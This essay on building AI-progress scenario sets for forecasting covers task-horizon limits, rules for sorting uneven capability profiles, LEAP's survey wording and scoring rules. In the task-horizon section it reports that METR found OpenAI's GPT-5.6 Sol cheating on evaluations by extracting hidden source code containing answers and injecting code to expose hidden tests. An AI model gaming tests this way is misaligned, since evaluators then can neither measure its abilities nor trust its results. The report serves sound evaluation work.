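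The disadvantage of an open level is that it combines very different futures. It could include both AI that does an accountant's work as well as a good accountant and AI that makes discoveries no human could follow. This matters most for conditional forecasts, such as those economists have made for a "rapid" scenario. Suppose a forecaster expects annual economic growth of 4% with human-level AI and 20% with superintelligence, and considers human-level AI three times as likely as superintelligence within the top level. The average forecast for the level is then 8%, which is not the growth the forecaster expects in either case.

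A writer could split the top level at the point where AI surpasses the best humans at most tasks. This is worthwhile if forecasters give the upper part a meaningful probability and some decision depends on the distinction. A government might plan retraining for human-level AI but international controls for superintelligence. If forecasters give the whole top level only 3%, a split would mostly produce numbers too small to compare. The organisers could instead ask one follow-up question: "If AI reaches the top level, how likely is it to surpass the best humans at most tasks?" This keeps the main list short, and the organisers can add detail in later surveys without changing the levels.

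### The limits of long-task tests

A split or a boundary is useful only if someone can tell which side a system is on, and task horizons become unreliable well before the top level. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to the time each task takes a person, then finding where the curve crosses 50%. If the system succeeds at nearly all the tasks, that point lies where there is little or no data, which is why METR warns about values above 16 hours. METR (2026) noted in March that none of its roughly 230 tasks took a person more than 30 hours. It also found that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

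The OECD's growth rules give time horizons for software tasks of 584 hours in "Progress Continues" and roughly 90,000 hours in "Progress Accelerates". The midpoint, counted in doublings, is about 7,300 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work.

The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how wide the uncertainty can become. METR (2026) found that the system cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Two of the three estimates that result from counting these attempts differently have very wide confidence intervals:

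| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

That interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It stretches from below the OECD's 58 hours for "Progress Slows" to above the 7,300-hour halfway point, so the result could fit any scenario from slowing to accelerating progress.

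METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. So evaluators can sometimes rule out the top level without a reliable time-horizon estimate.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR usually measures a task's length by paying skilled people to complete it, so measuring a one-year task would mean paying someone for a year of work. Newsroom America reports that the tasks METR added in November 2026 are far longer, but their lengths are estimates.

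Even a reliable one-year horizon would not be enough to place AI in the top level, because METR's main tasks cover only software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be far shorter. To establish that AI matches people in every non-physical occupation, evaluators would need to compare it with professionals on samples of real work from many fields, including work that only experts can grade. Showing that AI falls short of this level is much easier, because a clear failure in a single occupation is enough.

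## Sorting mixed cases so that exactly one scenario applies

AI can advance far in one field and little in another, and a simple list of levels has no obvious place for the result. Suppose that in mid-2030 AI can solve mathematics problems that take a person over a month, but can control a simulated robot arm only for tasks of about an hour. By the figures Hobbs and colleagues give for the OECD scenarios, the mathematics fits "Progress Continues" and the robotics fits "Progress Slows". A forecaster who had given the two scenarios different probabilities would not know which had occurred.

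Mixed results like this are to be expected. GO-Science calls recent progress "jagged", with advances in some fields and persistent weaknesses in others. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected faster progress in mathematics and programming than in robotics, creativity and long-term planning. The four main OECD scenarios nevertheless assume that abilities keep advancing at roughly their current relative rates.

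The OECD rates AI on nine abilities, using a scale that ends at 5. In late 2024, four of the scores stood at 3 and five stood at 2. If none falls, they can combine in 3⁴ × 4⁵ = 82,944 ways by 2030. The OECD's scenarios and variants describe 11 of these combinations, plus a superintelligence that goes beyond the scale. Many of the others are implausible, but a scenario set used for forecasting needs a rule that could place any of them in a scenario.

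A profile can also mix the abilities of several systems. Suppose the best language model scores 4 on problem solving and 2 on physical manipulation, while a separate robot controller scores 2 and 3. Taking the best score for each ability gives 4 and 3, as in "Progress Continues", although no single system has both. The OECD's experts did not know whether general-purpose or specialised systems would prove more effective by 2030. A scenario set should therefore specify whether a profile describes a single system or the best score for each ability across systems.

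### Testing for gaps and overlaps

The easiest test takes one measure at a time, runs through its values from lowest to highest, and checks that each value belongs to exactly one level. The appliedAI Institute attaches figures to its three projections, and several values have no clear place:

| Measure | "Plateau" | "Continued Pace" | "Accelerated Pace" | Value with no clear place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
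| Score on the software benchmark SWE-bench | No figure | Approaches 90% | Over 95% | 92% |
| Cost of a humanoid robot | Over $50,000 | $20,000 to $30,000 | Under $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Productivity gain from AI in research and development | 10% to 20% | 50% to 70% | No figure | 35% |

The scenarios also overlap. The institute describes "Continued Pace" as a world with at least 50,000 new humanoid robots a year and "Accelerated Pace" as one with at least 100,000. But it also lists more than 50,000 a year as evidence for "Accelerated Pace", so a year with 60,000 new robots would support both.

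Even if exactly one scenario applies on each measure, a case can match different scenarios on different measures. The appliedAI Institute cites Anthropic's reports that AI raised productivity at the company by 67% and writes about 90% of its code. The productivity figure falls within the range for "Continued Pace", while the share of code is about what the institute expects in "Accelerated Pace". Both figures concern the automation of research and development, so even a single topic can produce a mixed case.

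A scenario writer can find such cases in advance by inventing a dozen uneven profiles and asking several people to sort them independently. If they understand the descriptions the same way but sort the profiles differently, the set needs an explicit sorting rule.

### One profile under different rules

The following example uses an invented AI system whose scores lie between two OECD scenarios.

| Indicator | "Progress Slows" | "Progress Continues" | Invented system |
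|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Metacognition | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotics | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Under the strictest rule, AI belongs to the highest scenario whose scores it reaches on every indicator. The invented system reaches all nine scores for "Progress Slows" but misses four for "Progress Continues", so it counts as "Progress Slows". This rule is clear, but one low score can decide the scenario, however high the others are. If AI reached human level on the seven mainly cognitive indicators while the two physical scores stayed at 2, it would still count as "Progress Slows", because "Progress Continues" requires a 3 for manipulation and robotics.

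Under a majority rule, a scenario can apply even if AI misses some of its scores. The invented system reaches the "Progress Continues" score on five of the nine indicators, a majority. But two of those five, language and social interaction, have the same score in both scenarios, so they don't help distinguish them. The system reaches the higher score on only three of the seven indicators that differ.

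The same flaw has a worse effect at the bottom of the range, where a majority rule would classify a complete standstill as slow progress. AI that had not changed since late 2024 would already reach five of the nine scores for "Progress Slows". Counting only the indicators that differ between neighbouring scenarios avoids this error, but it can produce ties, because "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows" differ on four indicators, which can split two to two.

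A majority rule must also count scores higher than the scenario requires as matches. If it counted only exact matches, a system could improve and be placed in a lower scenario. For example, a system with the scores 4 3 4 4 4 3 4 2 2, in the order of the table, exactly matches "Progress Continues" on six indicators and "Progress Slows" on five. If its problem solving and metacognition scores both rose to 5, it would match "Progress Continues" on only four and "Progress Slows" still on five. A writer can check any rule for this fault by raising the scores one at a time and confirming that the result never falls.

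Distance rules also take into account how far AI is from each score. The distance between an AI system and a scenario is:

D = w₁ × |x₁ − s₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − s₂| + … + w₉ × |x₉ − s₉|

Here x is the system's score on an indicator, s is the scenario's score, and w is the weight the writer gives the indicator. The scenario with the smallest distance applies.

If every weight is 1, the invented system is 3 steps from "Progress Slows", because its problem solving, metacognition and vision are each one level higher. It is 4 steps from "Progress Continues", because its creativity, knowledge, manipulation and robotics are each one level lower, so "Progress Slows" applies. If the writer leaves out the two physical scores, manipulation and robotics, the distances become 3 and 2, and "Progress Continues" applies. If the physical scores count half, the two scenarios tie at 3.

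The choice of weights can therefore decide the result. A labour ministry concerned mainly with office work has good reason to give robotics little weight, while a ministry planning care for the elderly has good reason to give it a lot. A shared set needs one published list of weights, fixed before anyone makes a forecast, so that people can't choose the weights afterwards to suit the result they want. A distance, like an average, also treats every step on every scale as equally large.

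The simplest approach is to sort by one measure. It has to take a different value in every scenario, and only problem solving and metacognition do so among the nine OECD indicators. Both rise by one point per scenario, from 2 in "Progress Stalls" to 5 in "Progress Accelerates". The invented system scores 4 on each, so either would put it in "Progress Continues". A task horizon with numerical boundaries works the same way and is easier to update. But sorting by one measure ignores all the others, so AI could reach "Progress Continues" through better problem solving even if its other eight abilities had not improved since 2024.

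The rules also give different results for less finely balanced cases. The table below adds AI that has not changed since late 2024, AI with human-level cognitive scores but physical scores of 2, and "Forgetful AI". "Forgetful AI" is an OECD variant of "Progress Continues" in which AI becomes more creative and better at checking its own work, but weak memory limits its problem solving and social skills.

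| Rule | Invented system | Unchanged since 2024 | Human-level cognition, weak robots | "Forgetful AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score reached | Slows | Stalls | Slows | Stalls |
| Majority of all nine | Continues | Slows | Accelerates | Continues |
| Summed distance, equal weights | Slows | Stalls | Accelerates | Continues |
| Problem solving alone | Continues | Stalls | Accelerates | Slows |

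Of these four rules, only summed distance places every OECD variant in the scenario that Hobbs and colleagues assign it to. This makes it the best choice for a set based on a profile of scores, provided the writer also fixes a tie-break. For example, a system with the scores 4 3 2 3 2 3 3 2 2 is better than the AI of 2024 only at language and social interaction, and it is 2 steps from both "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows". The writer could break ties by the problem-solving score, which would put this system in "Progress Stalls".

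### Variants that sit between two scenarios

The OECD's variants for stalled and slowed progress show how a recognisable kind of AI can fall between two levels. Their distances, with equal weights, are:

| Variant | Scenario it belongs to | Scores | Distance from its own scenario | Distance from the nearest other scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI as a Narrow Tool" | Stalls | 3 2 3 3 2 3 3 2 2 | 1 | 3 (Slows) |
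| "Simple AI Agents" | Stalls | 3 2 2 3 3 3 3 2 2 | 1 | 3 (Slows) |
| "Socially-Limited AI" | Slows | 4 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 2 | 1 | 3 (Stalls) |
| "Simple Robots" | Slows | 4 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 2 | 5 (Continues) |

In "AI as a Narrow Tool", developers use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make AI better at particular kinds of problem. This could produce programs that prove theorems, support medical diagnoses or help design materials. But the AI still loses track during long tasks and can't combine many small steps into a larger project.

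"Simple AI Agents" has almost the opposite pattern. AI becomes better at judging its own progress but no better at finding new solutions. It can handle simple computer tasks, as well as harder ones in fields with plenty of training data, such as software engineering.

If problem solving alone decided the level, "AI as a Narrow Tool" would move up to "Progress Slows" and "Simple AI Agents" would stay in "Progress Stalls". If metacognition decided it instead, they would swap places. The written descriptions are also ambiguous. Hobbs and colleagues describe the AI of "Progress Slows" as a useful assistant for computer tasks, which is close to what "Simple AI Agents" can do. A judge working from the text could easily place "Simple AI Agents" there, even though eight of its nine scores match "Progress Stalls".

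"Simple Robots" combines the cognitive scores of "Progress Slows" with the physical scores of "Progress Continues". Its robots can complete multi-step tasks despite changes in lighting, weather and clutter. With equal weights, it is closer to "Progress Slows", at a distance of 2 steps, than to "Progress Continues", at 5. If a care ministry gave each physical score a weight of 3, the distances would be 6 and 5, and the same AI would count as "Progress Continues".

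In "Socially-Limited AI", AI becomes better at analysing written descriptions of social situations. It still struggles in group conversations, remembers little about the people in them and can't maintain a consistent persona. It falls short of "Progress Slows" only in these social weaknesses, but under the strictest rule it would drop to "Progress Stalls".

Variants are useful for describing an outcome but work badly as extra answer options. If a survey offered both "Progress Slows" and "Simple Robots", some respondents would include the robots in their probability for "Progress Slows" and others would not. The organisers can avoid this by asking about the four main scenarios first, then adding a conditional question such as "If progress slows, how likely is it that robots will still reach a score of 3?"

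### Whether scenarios have to exclude one another

GO-Science states that its 2026 scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. For example, the world might look like "Augmented Growth" in 2028 and "Take-Off" in 2030.

Overlap between scenarios does no harm in planning. England's Department of Health and Social Care tested its policies against three of the scenarios, all of which assume advanced AI, because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern such AI. Two of the three assume the same level of capability, so they would overlap in a forecast of AI progress, but they let the department compare different effects on patients and staff.

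To use the set for forecasting, someone could start from its three capability trajectories and judge them only at the end of 2030, which would remove the problem of transitions. Mixed cases and gaps would remain. On the lowest trajectory, AI completes software tasks that take an experienced person days, and on the middle one, tasks that could take a month or longer. GO-Science doesn't specify where two-week tasks belong. A forecasting set would need a boundary between these two trajectories and a level for AI that stops improving in 2026.

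The appliedAI Institute takes the opposite position, arguing that its projections are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive because one of them will most closely describe what happens. This argument can work even though the descriptions have gaps, because choosing the closest projection would still give a single answer. For example, a robot that costs $35,000 fits none of the stated ranges, but its cost is closer to the "Continued Pace" range than to the "Plateau" range.

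However, this argument works only if the institute specifies what "closely" means. It tracks four drivers: new AI architectures, agents that work autonomously, the automation of research and development, and robotics. If architectures and automation matched "Accelerated Pace" while agents and robotics matched "Continued Pace", the drivers would be evenly split. The institute calls the automation of research and development the potential "swing factor" between these projections, which would make it a natural tie-breaker, but the institute doesn't present it as one.

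The omission matters because the institute gives these two projections probabilities of 50% and 45%. A different way of measuring closeness could move much of the total probability from one to the other. Some of the institute's recommendations, such as emergency plans for widespread job losses, apply only to "Accelerated Pace", so an official would need to know when that projection had come true.

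### Best match and distant futures

LEAP panelists choose the scenario that best matches the general level of AI progress, and each decides how to weigh fast progress in some abilities against slow progress in others. In the discussion under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Connacher Murphy explained that AI's weakest ability does not determine the answer.

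A best-match rule resembles a distance rule in which each judge chooses the weights. It suits prose descriptions because nobody has to turn the abilities they describe into scores. But two judges can agree on every fact and still give different answers. For the invented system above, a judge who gives robotics as much weight as other abilities would choose "Progress Slows", and one who ignores robotics would choose "Progress Continues". LEAP plans to have its panel vote on the outcome, so the result would depend partly on how many panelists give weight to robotics.

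Judges may also interpret the examples differently. Bouchard suspects that some people read a scenario's list of tasks as everything AI can do, while others read it as a small sample of thousands of similar abilities. If AI could do all the listed tasks but few others, only the first group would consider the scenario a perfect match.

The main advantage of best match is that, apart from ties, it always gives an answer, because some scenario must be the closest. This is also its main weakness, because the answer does not show how close the match is. On the OECD scores, for example, AI unchanged since 2024 would be 0 steps from "Progress Stalls". If some disaster reduced all nine scores to 1, AI would be 13 steps away, but "Progress Stalls" would still be the closest scenario.

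An example from Bouchard shows how this can make a forecast misleading. She imagines a forecaster who sees a 51% chance of a "Singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, by the end of 2030, and a 49% chance that AI makes no meaningful progress. She uses the example to question how LEAP turns predicted votes into probabilities, but the forecast would be misleading even if LEAP asked for probabilities directly. It would then appear as 51% for "rapid" and 49% for "slow". The "rapid" scenario describes AI that writes prize-winning novels, and the "slow" scenario describes AI that is a capable assistant, but this forecaster expects neither.

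The organisers can reduce the problem by recording how well the chosen scenario fits. If experts score the systems, the organisers can publish the distances to the two closest scenarios, such as 3 and 4 for the invented system. If the survey describes the scenarios in prose, they can ask whether AI falls short of the chosen scenario, roughly fits it or goes beyond it. Respondents would still choose exactly one scenario, but the results would distinguish a standstill from LEAP's "slow progress".

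## Asking forecasters for probabilities and settling the outcome

Forecasts can mislead even when the scenarios are well defined, if the survey question isn't the one readers want answered. LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress is a well-documented example.

In the first wave of the survey, Murphy and colleagues asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The average answers were 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". But the first version of the report, which the Forecasting Research Institute released in November 2025, presented these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves. A footnote described the figures differently, as participants' estimates of the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

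### Three versions of one question

The blogger titotal, following up an objection by Yarrow Bouchard, separated three questions that are easy to confuse:

- **Question 0:** What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- **Question 1:** What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- **Question 2:** What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Most readers want the answer to question 0. Murphy and colleagues asked question 2, described something like question 1 in the footnote, and reported the results as if they had asked question 0.

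The three answers differ even for a forecaster who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, the forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% probability and imagines a panel of 57 people who are fallible and lean slightly towards "rapid":

| If progress is | Probability | Chance that "rapid" is the panel's top choice | Panelists who choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 23% | 90% | 49 of 57 |
| Not rapid | 77% | 20% | 11 of 57 |

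The answer to question 0 is 23%. For question 1, the forecaster has to add the chance that the panel correctly chooses "rapid" to the chance that it does so by mistake:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

For question 2, the forecaster averages the two possible vote counts:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20 panelists, or 35% of the panel

(The post gives 13 panelists for the second case, but its result of 35% is correct for 11, and 13 would give 37%.) The example doesn't depend on the lean towards "rapid". If the panel had a 10% chance of error in either direction, the answer to question 1 would still be 28%, because the forecaster thinks slower progress is much more likely and so has to allow for more mistakes in that case.

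The best answer to question 2 also depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise the squared error, the forecaster should report the average, 35%. If they penalise the absolute error, the forecaster should report the median, 11 panelists or about 20%. LEAP uses squared error for estimates of this kind.

This partly answers a puzzle that Bouchard raised in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. She imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so she thought that someone who saw a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%. That is correct if the penalty is the size of the error. If the penalty is the squared error, the best answer is the probability itself, 51%. But respondents would have to know this and work it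 out after reading three and a half pages of scenarios.

Outside such clear-cut cases, nobody can recover a forecaster's probability from a predicted vote share alone. Let s be the predicted share for "rapid", a the share the forecaster expects if progress is rapid, and b the share if it isn't. The forecaster's probability of rapid progress is then:

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

An answer of 23% could therefore reflect very different beliefs:

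| Expected share if progress is rapid | Expected share if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 86% | 19% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

These calculations assume that respondents answered the question as written, but David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said afterwards that he had misread it. titotal suspects that many others did too. If so, the average of 23% combines answers to different questions.

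### The defence, the correction and the replacements

The report asks about votes in order to measure, over time, how accurate different groups of forecasters are. That requires questions with a definite answer, and a vote count provides one even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid.

Ezra Karger, a co-author, also argued that asking forecasters to predict their peers' answers keeps their stubbornness out of the forecast. A forecaster might insist that the world is closest to "rapid" whatever happens, but still predict accurately what other experts will say. A commenter on titotal's post added that people may answer more honestly when a question is about others, because they don't have to admit to an unpopular view.

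titotal accepted that some questions need to be scorable but doubted that one question could separate Bob's view from the panel's. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" might believe that rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel will recognise it. Another might give the same answer in the belief that the panel votes at random.

Finally, Karger argued that the error had little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood, since this was one question out of 18. But the question was also one of the few about AI progress in general, and the Institute had cited it twice when announcing the results.

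By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the "rapid" scenario. This is accurate, but it doesn't answer question 0.

titotal proposed three replacement questions:

- **A:** What are the chances that progress will be slow, moderate or rapid?
- **B:** What are the chances that each of these will be the panel's most common answer?
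- **C:** If progress really is rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so? (And the same for the other scenarios.)

The forecaster in the example would answer 23% to A, 36% to B and 86% to C. The answer to A shows what the forecaster believes, and the organisers can score B once the panel has voted. According to titotal, they can score C as well, but C is conditional on the forecaster's own view of what happened, so the organisers would have to ask each forecaster in 2030 which scenario they think came about.

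LEAP has since used a question much like B. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. This is a real probability, but it is the probability that experts will agree AGI exists, not that AGI will exist. The heading above the result omits this distinction and states that most experts expect AGI before 2100.

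### Ways to settle the outcome

A measured threshold is the easiest way to settle a forecast. Another LEAP question, for example, is about the highest score AI will achieve on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems. Anyone can look up the answer, and the forecasters' opinions can't affect it.

The measure may change, as METR's task collection did, or disappear. A threshold therefore needs a named version of the test and a substitute. Murphy and colleagues, for example, will use a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis to measure the share of American work hours that involve generative AI. If there is no new edition, they will choose a similar study, and if that isn't possible either, they will ask the LEAP panel for its best estimate.

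Appointed judges can assess things that no test measures. LEAP asks whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of unsolved problems in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, decides whether a problem has been solved. If people solved it with AI's help, five mathematicians who specialise in the field vote on whether the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

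The weakness of this method is that different judges might have decided a three-to-two case the other way. For a set of capability scenarios, the organisers should therefore appoint the judges before the target date, give them written criteria and publish their reasons. A judge could then assign an uneven result to a scenario even if no one had foreseen that result.

LEAP will settle its scenario question by a panel vote in December 2030. A large panel reduces the influence of any one person's interpretation, but the result still depends on who the panelists are. The Institute plans to keep the panel at roughly 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists, and to recruit a new panel if necessary. The vote will only establish what the panel thinks, but the report calls this method "ground truth", a term it also uses for official employment statistics.

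Organisers who ask forecasters for the most likely scenario also need a rule for turning the panel's votes into a single outcome. Suppose 25% of the panel votes for "slow", 35% for "moderate" and 40% for "rapid". "Rapid" has the most votes, but 60% of the panel thinks progress was slower. Because the levels have an order, the organisers could use the median vote, which is "moderate". LEAP doesn't need such a rule because it asks forecasters to predict the vote shares.

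Panelists who vote in 2030 may also have made forecasts in 2025, so someone who predicted a large vote for "rapid" has a small incentive to vote for it. Murphy and colleagues plan to reward honest voting with a method that compares each person's answers with other people's, but they haven't yet chosen one. Using separate groups of forecasters and voters would remove the problem more simply.

If numerical thresholds separate the scenarios, it is reasonable to settle the outcome by measurement and have appointed judges decide only if the measure fails. A panel vote suits scenarios described in prose, because no single measurement could determine which one occurred.

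### Forecasting other people's answers

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues studied how to reward forecasters when the true answer will arrive late or never. They replaced the outcome with a proxy, such as a suitable average of other people's forecasts, so that organisers can score a forecast at once. Using data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, they showed that when there were few questions, these scores could compete with ordinary ones for judging forecasters' accuracy.

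Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a related method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), rewarding forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters would say. If the other group is trying to be accurate, the best way to predict its answer is usually to try to work out the true answer. On questions whose answers later became known, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy. The researchers then applied the method to a question whose answer could not be observed, how different public health policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

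Connacher Murphy cited both papers in defence of LEAP's question, but they support it only in part. The papers' methods compare forecasts with other forecasts of the same event, whereas LEAP asks forecasters to predict how panelists will vote five years later, after seeing what happened. Panelists in 2030 will know far more than any forecaster in 2025, which makes their votes a better guide to the truth. But their votes will also depend on how they interpret the scenarios, and forecasters have to predict that too.

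Under all such methods, a forecaster who has good evidence that others lack will score worse by reporting it, at least until the evidence spreads. So an AI researcher who had seen an unpublished breakthrough might rationally predict the conventional answer. For a question such as "How likely is transformative advance?", organisers should also ask for the forecaster's own belief, even if they can't score it.

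### How the list of options changes the answers

A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It suggests that repeated surveys of the same people, such as LEAP, may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. But if the list of options biases the answers, repeating the survey will repeat the bias, though the trend may be informative even when the percentages are wrong.

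One such bias, called partition dependence, comes from how the list divides up the future. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people assign probabilities too close to an even split among the options they see. They suggested that people start by giving each option the same probability and then don't adjust far enough. The effect appeared both when the options were separate events and when they were ranges of a number. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible.

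A simple model shows what this could do to AI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster really gives rapid progress a 10% chance, but the reported probability is 70% belief and 30% even split:

| List of options | Calculation for rapid progress | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 33.3% | 17% |
| Plateau, slow, moderate, rapid | 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% | 14.5% |
| Slow, moderate, human-level, superhuman | 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% | 22% |

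In the last row, rapid progress consists of two options, so its total starts from 50%. The invented weights illustrate how adding a plateau or splitting the top level could change the result even if no one's beliefs changed. Leaving out a plateau, as LEAP does, may therefore affect the forecasts for faster progress as well as those for slow progress.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains a related effect. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is:

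P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event to be more likely when someone breaks its description into parts. In one experiment, students estimated a 58% probability that a random death in the United States was due to "natural causes". When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

The same could happen with a plateau. Suppose "AI progress stalls" has a support of 2 and "AI progress doesn't stall" has 8, so a stall has a probability of 20%. If the survey instead mentions three routes to a stall (a shortage of data, a collapse in investment and a government ban), each might have a support of 1. Their total of 3 would raise the probability to 3/11, or 27%. Scenario writers should describe the routes to every level in similar detail or leave all routes out of the question.

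The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first.

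The order of the questions may explain part of this 69-year gap. Researchers who got the occupation version had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to become automatable, which may have drawn their attention to the obstacles. Some people also think that an occupation is more than the sum of its tasks, as Murphy pointed out to Bouchard.

In the previous year's edition, the two dates were 2060 and 2164, so both forecasts had moved much earlier but were still far apart. LEAP's 2026 definition of AGI refers to both tasks and occupations, so it doesn't settle which wording is better.

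The format of the answer can matter even more when probabilities are small. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Murphy replied that this was mainly a problem of measuring very low probabilities, not of wording in general. That is a fair distinction, but some forecasters may consider a plateau or superintelligence very unlikely, and their answers could be similarly unstable.

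Organisers can apply Bouchard's test to the list of scenarios itself by showing different versions of it to different groups. One randomly chosen group could see LEAP's three scenarios, and another could see those three plus a plateau. If the second group gives "rapid" a much lower probability, the organisers should publish both results. Murphy says LEAP includes experiments on the effects of wording.

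For numerical levels, organisers can also ask for a forecast before showing the levels. LEAP already asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of many quantities. A forecaster whose median for the task horizon is 184 hours has given a 50% chance to each side of a 184-hour boundary without seeing the levels. For the outer levels, organisers have to fit a curve that extends beyond the forecaster's answers, and Murphy and colleagues warn that such estimates are less reliable. Asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles as well would reduce this problem.

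### Scoring forecasts of ordered levels

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known one is the Brier score, which LEAP uses for probabilities. For each level, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the level that occurred and 0 for the others. The score is the sum of the squared differences, so lower is better.

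Suppose the outcome is transformative advance, and two forecasters had given these probabilities:

| Forecaster | Plateau | Incremental | Substantial | Transformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Ben | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Ana's Brier score is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.9² = 1.22. Ben's is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.9² = 1.22. They tie, even though Ana expected AI to keep advancing quickly and Ben expected it to stand still. The Brier score doesn't depend on the order of the levels, so a forecaster who gives 60% to the level next to the outcome scores no better than one who gives 60% to the level furthest from it.

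The ranked probability score, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed in 1969, takes the order into account. It adds up the probabilities from the bottom level and compares each running total with the outcome:

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)²

F₁ is the probability of a plateau, F₂ the probability of a plateau or incremental advance, and F₃ the probability of anything short of transformative advance. Each O is 1 if the outcome falls within the corresponding range and 0 if it doesn't. Here all three O values are 0.

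| Forecaster | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.91 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.81 |

Ana now scores much better. The rule in effect scores a yes-or-no forecast at each boundary, and Ben was badly wrong about all three, while Ana was badly wrong only about the last. The ranked score is also proper, so it is the better choice for levels that run from plateau to transformative advance. It isn't suitable for scenarios without a natural order, such as two that differ only in who controls AI.

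The ranked score gives each boundary the same weight. If a government cares most about the boundary between substantial and transformative advance, the organisers can give that boundary more weight, and the rule remains proper provided that they announce the change beforehand.

Even under a proper scoring rule, large prizes for the best performers can encourage extreme forecasts, as Murphy and colleagues note. Suppose 300 people answer a single yes-or-no question and only those with the best score share a prize. Someone who thinks "yes" is 23% likely has little hope of winning by reporting 23%, because bolder forecasters will score better whatever the answer. Reporting 100% gives them at least a 23% chance of a share. Payments that rise in proportion to the score remove this incentive.

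One outcome is also weak evidence of who forecasts well. Transformative advance could happen even if 10% was a sensible probability for it. A scenario question produces only one outcome per target date, so organisers who want to compare forecasters need many other questions that resolve sooner.

### Whether to attach probabilities at all

Some scenario writers, including Hobbs and colleagues, think it is better to give no probabilities when the uncertainty is so great. In a set that leaves out some plausible futures, as the OECD's does, probabilities that added up to 100% would be wrong. An official who saw 5% beside a scenario might also stop preparing for it, even if it would do great damage.

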